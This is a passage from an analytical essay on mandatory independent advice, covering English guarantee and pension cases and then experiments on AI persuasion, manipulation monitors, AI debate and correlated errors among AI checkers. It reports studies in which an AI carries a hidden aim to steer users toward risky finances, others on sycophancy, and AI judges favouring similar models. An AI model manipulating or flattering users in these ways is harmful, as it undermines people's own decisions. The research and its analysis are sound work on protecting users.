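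The court's answer addresses Mrs Etridge's case but not the barrister's general point. Nobody can know what she would have done, partly because Mr Ellis never gave her the chance to decide. It seems fairer for a solicitor who signs a false certificate to bear this uncertainty than for his client to bear it. The all-or-nothing result also looks harsh. If there was a 30 percent chance that she would have refused, proportional damages would have been about £39,600.

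### How much a solicitor has to ask

The eighth *Etridge* appeal was also a claim against a solicitor. In 1993 Mrs Kenyon-Brown and her husband mortgaged their holiday cottage to secure his debts without limit. The solicitor, Mr Banks, noted that she was happy to go along with it and did not want him to go into detail. He also noted that he had warned her and that she seemed "totally unconcerned".

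She lost at trial, but a majority of the Court of Appeal allowed her appeal, according to Estates Gazette's *Kenyon-Brown v Desmond Banks & Co*. The majority thought Mr Banks should have considered whether the mortgage was in her interests in the widest sense. He had not asked why she was willing to sign. If he had, he might have learned that her husband had told her she would go bankrupt if she didn't sign, and that she doubted the marriage would last but wanted to keep the peace until their son was older. The court still sent the case back for a decision on whether better advice would have made any difference.

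The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision in 2001. Lord Scott thought that questioning Mrs Kenyon-Brown about the future of her marriage would have been "an unpardonable impertinence". Law Gazette's *Lords reduce the duty to wives* described the ruling as a drastic limit on the solicitor's role. Auchmuty thinks, though, that she might have won under the core minimum that the same judgment introduced for future cases. Solicitors now have to explain more about the money, although they don't have to ask as much about the marriage.

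Narrowing the solicitor's duty also narrows the client's claim against the solicitor without reducing the lender's protection, so the client bears more of the loss. Mrs Gill had no good claim against anyone except her husband, because her solicitor had advised competently on the wrong figure and the bank was entitled to rely on the certificate.

### When the certificate fails the lender

A solicitor's certificate can protect a lender even if the advice achieved very little. In a case reported in The Independent's *Bank fulfilled duty to wife*, the bank could rely on the certificate from the wife's solicitor even though Lord Justice Glidewell accepted that a court might find she had signed under undue influence, and that she had arguably not fully understood the solicitor.

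But a lender that skips its own part of the procedure can lose this protection. A law firm had certified to HSBC that it had advised an elderly woman who was mortgaging land to secure her son's borrowing. According to Estates Gazette's *Banks depart from the requirements laid down in Etridge at their peril*, the judge accepted in 2015 that the firm had given her no advice. HSBC could not produce any communication with her, and may not have given the firm enough information. The judge ruled that the mortgage was unenforceable, although the woman might have signed it anyway.

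This is the opposite of Mrs Etridge's result. A guarantor who was misled or unduly influenced can keep her property if the bank has not followed the procedure, without proving that good advice would have changed her mind. She does have to prove this if she sues her solicitor. A valid certificate therefore leaves her with only the harder claim, the one against the solicitor.

Tara Welsh's case shows how much a lender may have to prove. Welsh, who made car seat covers, guaranteed up to £1 million of a company's debts in 2006. Her husband's business associate ran the company. The bank later demanded £835,231 from her, a formal step towards making her bankrupt. In *Tara Welsh v Bank of Ireland (UK) Plc* (2013), heard in the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, the bank argued that she had received independent legal advice and that it could rely on this. It had the solicitor's letter and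 a certificate in her handwriting.

The wife said that the meeting had lasted 15 minutes and that the solicitor had given her a card with the words to copy. The solicitor said it had lasted about 45 minutes and denied using a card. They agreed that she had said she didn't have a million pounds, and that her husband was in the room. The solicitor had no notes of the meeting when he gave evidence, and admitted that he was not familiar with *Etridge*.

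The court set aside the demand because the bank had no evidence that it had contacted her directly, and the solicitor's short letter did not prove that he had covered the core minimum. She only had to show an arguable defence at this stage, so the bank could still have sued her and won at a full trial. But she avoided immediate bankruptcy proceedings, while her husband, who had signed an identical guarantee, went bankrupt.

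A lender can also lose its protection if it ignores an obvious problem. In *National Westminster Bank Plc v Amin and Another* (2002), the House of Lords sent the case to trial partly because the bank knew, or should have known, that the people who had put up their home as security might have difficulty with the language.

### Pension clients who insist

British pension advisers call a client *insistent* if she rejects their recommendation and asks them to arrange a different transaction. Ellis reported in *FCA ready to leave insistent clients in advisers' hands* that the regulator would not ban pension transfers against advice and would let each firm decide whether to arrange them. A category like this is unavoidable if advisers cannot veto the client's decision.

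The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* explains how firms can meet their wider duties. The firm should tell the client that it has not recommended the transaction, why not, and what the risks are. The client should then acknowledge that the transaction goes against the recommendation and is being made at her request. The firm should keep this acknowledgement and a record of the advice, the process and its communications with her.

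Where possible, the acknowledgement should be in the client's own words. The FCA's *Pension reforms and insistent clients* warned that clients might see a disclaimer as "just another form to sign". Even a handwritten acknowledgement may not be in the client's own words, as Ms Welsh's certificate shows.

Firms misused the category in several ways. Some gave such unclear advice that they had too many insistent clients. Some carried out what the FCA called a "papering exercise", recording a client as insistent when that was clearly not what had happened. Others advised against a transfer and then recommended an unsuitable product for the money. In a review of transfers that employers had encouraged with improved offers, 59 percent of cases involved insistent clients. The FCA found that 34 percent of the cases were unsuitable and 74 percent had disclosure failings.

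Contingent charging gave firms a strong reason to misuse the insistent-client category. An adviser whose client insisted on transferring earned the full fee and had a document that placed responsibility for the decision on the client. The high share of insistent clients does not prove misuse, however, since people who take advice only because the law requires it are more likely to reject it.

The regulator responded with warnings and then proposed five steps, which became the Handbook guidance. In *FCA insistent client proposals won't lessen DB transfer risks, advisers warn*, McKeever reports that the financial planner Keith Churchouse called the proposals useful but warned that the risks of these transfers remained very high. A dishonest firm can also use guidance about paperwork to learn what to put in the file. A better check would be for someone outside the firm to phone the client and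 ask what the adviser had recommended.

### What liability does to advice

Liability gives advisers a reason to be careful, but what they are careful about depends on what they can be sued for.

| The adviser is liable for | What the adviser gains from | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | Avoiding deals that might fail | Warns against good deals, charges much more or refuses the work |
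| Failing to follow the procedure | Completing each step and recording it | Does little beyond the required steps |
| Nothing | Whatever brings in fees or protects a reputation | Has no financial reason to be careful if clients cannot judge the advice |

Suppose a solicitor charges £500 to advise on a guarantee of £100,000, and must pay the full amount if the business fails and the bank calls in the guarantee. Even a 1 percent risk of failure costs him £1,000 on average, twice his fee. He will refuse the work, advise everyone not to sign, or charge the family enough to cover the risk, in effect selling them insurance as well as advice.

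None of the requirements described above goes this far. English solicitors are liable mainly for failing to give the required explanation. Pension firms are in between, because they are liable only if the advice was unsuitable when they gave it, but the amount they owe depends on later investment returns and annuity prices. An adviser can also be liable in law but have little to fear in practice, as Mr Ellis's firm did.

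*Defensive advice* is advice that an adviser gives to protect himself when something else would serve the client better. An adviser who fears being blamed for a bad outcome may tell a seriously ill client to keep a pension she will not live to draw. If he fears only a procedural claim, he may write a long letter that strengthens the firm's defence but makes the important warning harder to find.

However, some steps that protect the adviser also help the client. After *Etridge*, a professional liability specialist writing for the Law Society of Scotland told solicitors to keep good records, consider a separate meeting with the wife and follow up with a letter. He warned that solicitors would be the only people "in the firing line" if the lender could not enforce its security. In one case he mentioned, someone had collected the letter from the solicitor's office and the wife said she had never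 seen it. A follow-up letter gives the wife another chance to reconsider if it reaches her before she signs. After that, it mainly helps the solicitor.

Advisers can also protect themselves by turning clients away. According to Ellis, in *FCA outlines five steps for handling insistent clients*, some were unwilling to arrange transactions for insistent clients. One advice firm says on its website, in *Are You An Insistent Client?*, that it cannot act for such clients because its insurers will not cover the work. A client may be legally free to reject the advice, but an insurer's refusal to cover advisers can make it hard for her to find anyone who will carry out her decision. When advice is compulsory, a loss of advisers from the market also harms people who would follow the advice, because they cannot go ahead without getting it.

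Insurance is still necessary, since a successful claim is worth little if the adviser cannot pay. It also weakens the deterrent, because the insurer pays most of the claim and the firm may notice only a higher premium. A compensation fund helps when the firm has failed, but because payments were capped, many steelworkers did not recover their full losses. The industry pays for the fund, so careful firms also cover some of the losses that failed firms caused.

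### Does the stronger party benefit most?

Critics say these requirements protect the stronger party from liability. The gatekeeper usually checks that the person received advice, but not whether the advice was good. Auchmuty argues that by the time *Etridge* reached the House of Lords, lenders had shifted the whole burden of protecting wives onto solicitors. Reynolds Porter Chamberlain reports that Lord Hobhouse thought the old practice had produced a fiction of "free and informed consent".

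Defenders reply that lenders would not accept family homes as security without this certainty. The bank's protection also has conditions, as HSBC discovered. The bank must write to the wife and send her solicitor the figures, and both steps can help her before she signs.

They also reply that the client can sue the adviser. That right has some value, particularly if the adviser is insured and kept poor records. But the client first has to discover that the advice was bad, find the money to sue, and prove that she would have acted differently. She can also run out of time to sue. Estates Gazette describes a woman who learned in 1994 that earlier advice had been inadequate, lost her flat to the bank the next year, and then sued several solicitors. One of the firms disputed that better advice would have changed her decision and argued that she had sued too late.

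The critics are largely right about what happens once a loan backed by an English guarantee has gone bad. A bank that followed the procedure will usually keep its security, while the wife is left with an uncertain claim. But they may be wrong about the requirement as a whole, because it also protects an unknown number of wives who hear the advice and refuse to sign.

The claim fits British Steel less well. The certificates protected the pension trustees, but it was the advisers, not the trustees, who had talked members into leaving, and the advisers could be made to pay compensation. Members were also better placed than Mrs Etridge once the FCA's redress scheme began, because firms had to review their own advice even if clients did not sue. Prenuptial agreements are more like loan guarantees, since the poorer partner's lawyer makes the agreement safer for the richer partner, though *Thorne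 v Kennedy* shows that this protection can fail.

The argument about lending also doesn't justify making claims against advisers so difficult. If a solicitor has falsely certified that he gave advice, a court could require him to prove that the client would have signed anyway. The bank would keep its security, so it would have no new reason to refuse the loan.

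## Experiments on checking a persuasive AI with a second opinion

Mandatory advice works only if an independent professional can counter what the interested party has told the person making the decision. Bridget O'Brien had no solicitor, but if she had, the solicitor would have had to counter a worried accountant. Advisers may soon have to counter AI chatbots, which recent experiments suggest are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Researchers have begun to test ways of protecting people from that influence, though mostly on matters far less serious than a mortgage or a pension.

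### How persuasive the AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

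| Human persuaders | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

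Coaching didn't make the debaters as persuasive as the AI. The researchers gave 43 of them eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they were about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

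People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This is a serious problem for a human adviser, who would need over an hour to check 37 claims at two minutes each. Limiting how much an AI salesman may write, and how quickly, might protect people even without an adviser, but it would also reduce the useful information they receive.

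In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

That result matters because changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own April 2026 paper, which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. The information-heavy conversations that changed attitudes most were less effective at getting people to take political action. A safeguard that protects people's opinions may therefore do less to protect their decisions, and most experiments on safeguards have measured opinions.

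The effects had also faded by a follow-up in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up cannot show how much persuasion wears off during a waiting period of 24 hours or seven days. A guarantee signed on the day of the conversation also remains binding after the person returns to their old opinion.

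The persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and no one could lose more than £1. Someone risking a house may examine an AI's claims more carefully, or may trust a spouse more than any chatbot. But a real seller's AI could talk to a customer every day for weeks.

### Warnings before the conversation

One simple protection is a notice telling people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning that AI models can be told to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. They then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI, which usually argued against their original view. The first experiment covered housing policy, and the second covered a range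 of political questions.

Participants who received the warning changed their views about 48 percent less than those who didn't. Across the experiments combined, the reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the AI hadn't moved people very far on some topics. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

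Orchinik and Rand found that the warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. However, the experiments could not show whether warned people reached better conclusions, because most of the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. A warning may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

A notice in a real transaction would probably have less effect. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 312 of the 2,361 recruits for failing checks for inattention or automated responses. Such checks would have excluded Mrs O'Brien, who signed a bank's letter without reading it. The experiments also didn't test an AI that adjusts its approach in response to the warning. In the coin-jar experiment, human advisers exaggerated more when clients knew about the advisers' conflict of interest, and a company could instruct its AI to compensate for a warning in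 the same way.

### A watchdog during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation with an AI and displays a barking cartoon dog when it detects manipulation. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative moments, including flattery, invented personal memories and a glowing description of a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative.

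They divided the participants into five groups of 30 and recorded how often people followed the manipulative recommendations.

| Protection | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically clear effect. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of the group that received this warning.

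This evidence is encouraging but tentative. The study mainly measured whether participants flagged manipulative messages themselves, and none of the protections clearly increased flagging. Four-fifths of participants never flagged a message. The benefit appeared on a secondary measure, in a group of 30 people.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that requiring a written reply would work best, because it would make people stop and think. The requirement did not clearly beat having no protection. The difference between the two live warnings could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that compulsion backfired. But people could type anything to continue, just as a pension client can sign an acknowledgement of risk without thinking about it.

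The watchdog resembles an independent adviser in one respect, because it ran on a different model from the chatbot it monitored. Its judgements differed from the researchers' script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, mostly because it raised extra alarms. It also prompted people to reconsider without recommending what to do. A traveller warned that an AI is favouring one hotel can compare the reviews in a minute, but someone given the same warning about a pension transfer still doesn't know whether to transfer.

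### Exposing the AI's tactics

In the experiment closest to personal advice, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) recruited 488 people to ask an AI about a topic such as managing their money. The researchers had given the AI a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person towards high-risk financial decisions. For about half of the participants, an interface called DISARM began labelling the manipulation after the AI's third reply. It highlighted the manipulative words, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve.

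The labels cut people's average movement towards the belief the AI was promoting by 78 percent, from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3. This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, and it came from an experiment in which the AI was working against the person it was advising.

The labels, however, came from the manipulative AI itself. Before each reply, it produced a plan stating its tactic and aim, and DISARM displayed information from that plan. A solicitor advising a wife has no such access to her husband's plans, which makes her much harder to protect. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate AI that could read only the conversation, its labels matched those of two researchers barely more often than chance. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other, so the task is hard for people too.

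The watchdog seems to have done better because its task was simpler. It looked for five broad kinds of behaviour that the script made fairly obvious, whereas DISARM had to identify 17 tactics and the motive behind them. An independent adviser on a real sale would have the harder task and wouldn't see the seller's instructions.

Even accurate labels did not make most people confront the AI. About 40 percent of the messages from people who used DISARM showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the AI's motives. The labels also reduced people's trust in the AI's good intentions more than they reduced people's intention to follow its advice. As with Ms Thorne's prenuptial agreement, understanding the situation was not always enough to change what people planned to do.

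Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking when they would do better to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they could not leave early without abandoning the study. They did not have to make a financial decision. The researchers also chose topics on which beliefs had moved a lot in earlier work and each participant was fairly unsure, so both the danger and the protection may look larger than they would elsewhere.

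### Second opinions on an AI's answer

Warnings and labels describe the AI but don't show whether it is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in *Does More Advice Help?*. People judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for each and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of another person who had judged the same review.

The researchers measured *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which means rejecting it when it is right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, automatically showing second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not clearly change. In the second experiment, with 516 people, accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people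 less likely to follow it, whether or not the AI was right.

A made-up example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 of the 20 reviews, and people accept 60 percent of its wrong answers and reject 20 percent of its right ones. They make three mistakes of each kind, or six in total. If a second opinion cuts over-reliance to 45 percent but raises under-reliance to 25 percent, they make 2.25 mistakes of the first kind and 3.75 of the second, which is still six.

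If the AI works for a seller, it might be wrong in 15 of the 20 cases. With the same percentages, the second opinion would then reduce total mistakes from ten to eight. A mandate is therefore easier to justify when the first recommendation is often bad, as it was for the British Steel pensions.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion by clicking a button. Among everyone who had this option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. Those who asked at least once avoided the extra under-reliance, but only in the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

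This result only weakly supports letting people choose whether to get a second opinion. Those who asked for one may already have been more careful, even though the researchers compared them with similar people who had no second opinions. More importantly, someone an AI has just persuaded may see no reason to ask. In Sah and Loewenstein's dot experiment, people who passed up an optional second adviser did badly because the first adviser exaggerated anyway.

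Lu and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether they described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI. But all the opinions came from people, so the experiment shows how people react to the label and cannot show what happens if the second AI tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

The task was also a poor model of a serious decision. The reviews were almost 300 words each and nearly 6,000 words in total, but the typical participant in the first experiment finished in about three minutes. That is too little time to read them all, so many participants probably relied on the two answers instead of reading. Someone deciding about a pension has more reason to ask why the advisers disagree, and the second opinions in these experiments gave no reasons.

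The 2026 experiments are more realistic because they used whole conversations and modern chatbots. But they tested warnings and labels, so they do not show whether a second opinion on the decision itself would avoid the trade-off that Lu and colleagues found.

### When the second AI gives in

A second AI can make people easier to persuade if it ends up agreeing with the first. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for a conversation in which an AI tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and raised doubts. In two of those three groups, Yuu then said in the third of five rounds that it was convinced.

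People changed their attitudes more when Yuu gave in than when it held out to the end. They changed most when they had chatted with it beforehand about another habit, such as exercise or sleep.

Sasaki and Inaba wanted to make persuasion more effective, and healthy eating is a harmless use of the technique. A seller could also use it by adding a friendly assistant that asks a few sceptical questions and then recommends the deal. The customer might feel that someone had checked the offer for her.

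An honest adviser could have the same effect by accident, as Mrs Gill's solicitor did. An AI adviser that raised concerns, then withdrew them after a smooth answer from the seller's AI, could be worse than no adviser. This is another reason to hold the consultation in private and have the adviser form a view before reading the seller's replies.

Yuu was not an independent adviser, and participants had no reason to think it was protecting them. A professional-sounding AI that changes its position could have a larger or smaller effect.

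### Debates between two AIs

Another approach is to have a second AI argue the opposite case and let a person decide between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about stories they could not read. Two AIs that had the full text argued for different answers. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without help. Making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

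According to the researchers, this happens because a true answer is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one, since an opponent can point to evidence against the false one. The result is hopeful for anyone facing an AI salesman. If one AI makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, another can check them at the same speed and explain which ones are wrong.

The questions about the stories had definite answers, and both debaters had the evidence. But in a dispute about a guarantee, the bank and the husband may have figures that the adviser never sees. Many personal decisions also depend on what someone values, such as whether they care more about leaving money to their children or having a secure income, and a debate cannot establish the right answer to that question.

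*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong views. People judged the claims more accurately after two AIs had argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single AI. This comparison is important because someone who has heard only from an interested party is in much the same position as someone who consults a single AI. But the participants were judging facts and had nothing personal to lose by being wrong.

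### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested an independent AI adviser that people consulted between a persuasive conversation and a decision. English law encourages independent advice at that stage for guarantees and requires it for many pension transfers.

| Check | When it happened | Opinion on the question itself? | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Before the conversation | No | Political views, and in one experiment a choice between two charities |
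| Watchdog | During it | No | Details of a practice trip and presentation |
| Exposed tactics | During it | No | What they believed about a personal topic |
| Second opinion | Alongside the AI's answer | Yes, without reasons | Whether a film review was positive |
| Second AI as a fellow listener | During the conversation | Yes | How they felt about healthy eating |
| Debate | Before the verdict | Yes, from both sides | Questions of fact |

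Some evidence suggests that an AI adviser could undo another AI's persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with an AI led people to reject conspiracy theories, so an AI can correct beliefs that people already hold. But they also cite work in which AIs persuaded people to adopt such theories, so the same ability can also mislead people.

A useful trial would give people a choice with real money at stake, such as between two savings products, and have an AI argue for one of them. The researchers would then randomly assign people to decide immediately, wait a few days, see a human adviser or consult a separate AI. The first AI should recommend the better product in some cases and the worse one in others, because if it always recommended the worse one, an adviser who told everyone to reject its recommendation would seem to give excellent advice.

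The trial should also vary whether the second AI's advice is right. A person who follows good advice after hearing a bad argument may have understood what was wrong with the argument, or may have been persuaded by whichever AI came last. If people follow the second AI just as readily when it is wrong, the consultation has only moved their reliance from the first AI to the second.

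## Whether a second AI can be independent of the first

An AI adviser from a rival company would pass most of the usual tests of independence. It has no family tie to the seller, and its fee doesn't have to depend on the sale. But it is useful only if it detects the first AI's mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that rival models often make the same ones.

### Why rival models make the same mistakes

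Companies train language models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common online can reach every model. The companies also use similar methods afterwards, such as adjusting a model towards replies that people rate highly. If people prefer reassuring replies, every company that does this will tend to produce a reassuring model.

Two AIs can also make the same error because the person asking gives both of them the same wrong information. Two AIs given the wrong figure for Mrs Gill's loan would have helped her no more than two solicitors given the same figure.

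In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one set of test results, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

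Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When they had AIs mark other AIs' answers, the markers were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One marker from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. A second AI that checks the first one's recommendation could be too lenient for the same reason.

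### How nine judges become two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

To show what this costs, Kohli converted the panel into *effective votes*, the number of fully independent judges who would supply as much information. If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. For *k* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ*, it is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), because each judge's errors overlap with those of the other *k* − 1. Setting the two equal gives

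*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With *k* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.128, so the panel is equivalent to 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. At this correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. Two AIs would supply 1.44, so the second would add less than half an independent vote.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

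People were more independent than the models. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences. This comparison favours people, though, because the right answer was whatever most of them chose. If the models all read a sentence more literally than most people do, that counts as a shared mistake.

### A strong checker and a weak one

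Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted answers. On one test set, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Three of the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The study did not identify why errors were correlated across companies.

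Smaller models that anyone can download shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with a correlation of 0.07. The low correlation seems to favour using a weaker model as a checker, but these models were right only about 66 percent of the time.

Suppose a first AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 wrong. The table compares two possible checkers, using rounded figures from the study. The strong checker is as accurate as the first AI, and its errors correlate with the first AI's at 0.56. The weak checker is right 66 percent of the time, and its errors correlate with the first AI's at only 0.07.

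| | Strong checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it catches, out of 80 | 32 | 44 |
| Wrong answers it repeats, out of 80 | 48 | 36 |
| Right answers it disputes, out of 920 | 32 | 304 |

The weak checker catches more mistakes, but when it disagrees with the first AI, the first AI is right about seven times out of eight. A person who learned this from experience would soon stop listening to the checker.

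Using a different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. Ordinary language models repeated 96 percent of one classifier's most confident mistakes and 87 percent of the other's. If the errors had been independent, the language models would have repeated about half.

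### From judging tasks to personal advice

Most of these tasks have one accepted answer, and the models receive each item once. A decision about whether to give up a secure pension may have no single right answer, and a good adviser would ask questions before giving an opinion. Two AIs that asked different questions could disagree more usefully than two that had to choose between the same options.

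These studies also tested models that were meant to answer correctly. A seller may instruct its AI to mislead customers, and a rival model without those instructions would not share that source of error. The measured correlations may therefore overstate the problem when the first AI is deliberately biased. They are more relevant when the first AI is honest but mistaken, or when a seller looks for arguments that other AIs also tend to accept.

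AI models seem to share a habit of reassuring people who ask for personal advice, which could make a second AI's opinion less useful. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave 1,280 personal problems from Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another AI sorted the replies by approach. Between 91 and nearly 100 percent of the models' replies were reassuring, compared with 46 percent of the human replies. Humans more often challenged the person or simply gave practical instructions.

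Reassurance is sometimes appropriate, and human advice on Reddit can be cruel. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, experienced advice-givers rated its replies below the original model's. But two AIs that both start by reassuring the client are a poor check on a persuasive seller. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found a similar shared tendency in relationship advice. The advice of all four models it studied differed from a Reddit community's in the same direction, though to different degrees.

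### When the client is already persuaded

Someone who has just talked to a persuasive AI may present its conclusion to the second AI as her own opinion. This is a problem if the second AI is *sycophantic*, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user too readily. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models with simulated or reported patient beliefs that added no clinical information. The models still adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23 percent of conversations. Larger models and those with medical training changed their diagnosis less often, but still did so.

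*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to have behaved badly. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got an agreeable version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who got a less agreeable one. They also trusted the agreeable version more.

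In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models about choices such as renting or buying a home. Ending a statement with "right?" made older models more likely to agree, but made the newest ones less likely to. Ending it with "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45, by an average of 19.6 points. Part of that rise may be reasonable, since "maybe" weakens the claim. Even so, a client who wonders aloud whether she should sign may get more encouragement than a confident one.

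*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy may do limited harm. In its experiment, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money, and some then talked to an AI before choosing. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet on average, people who talked to it moved away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with those who had no conversation. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

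Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not compare their agreeable AI with having no conversation at all, so both sets of results can be right. But the investors in the later experiment had only their own first impressions to overcome, because nobody had spent a quarter of an hour persuading them.

As a simple precaution, the second AI can ask about the person's circumstances and read the contract before she tells it what she wants to do.

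### Choosing and instructing the second AI

The laws and bills described above all rely on human professionals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a different safeguard for conversational AI, a *fiduciary duty*, the kind of loyalty a solicitor owes a client. The AI would have to put the user's interests ahead of the company's wish to keep the user engaged. This duty would not require anyone to consult a second AI, and it suits an AI that acts as someone's adviser better than one that openly works for a seller.

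A law requiring a second AI would have to specify who chooses it. A seller would prefer one that rarely objects, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that some clients would too. A regulator could instead approve several models and assign one at random, much as the Dutch euthanasia network assigns a doctor. It could test each model on good and bad sample deals. It would need to repeat the tests often, because companies can change a model without notice. Parikh's tests cost a few dollars or less per model, so a regulator could afford to do this.

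Financial independence is easier to arrange. The client, the seller or the state could pay a flat fee, provided the advising AI's owner earns nothing extra from a sale. The rule would have to cover advertising and referral payments as well as fees. It would also have to exclude any AI supplied by the same company as the seller's AI.

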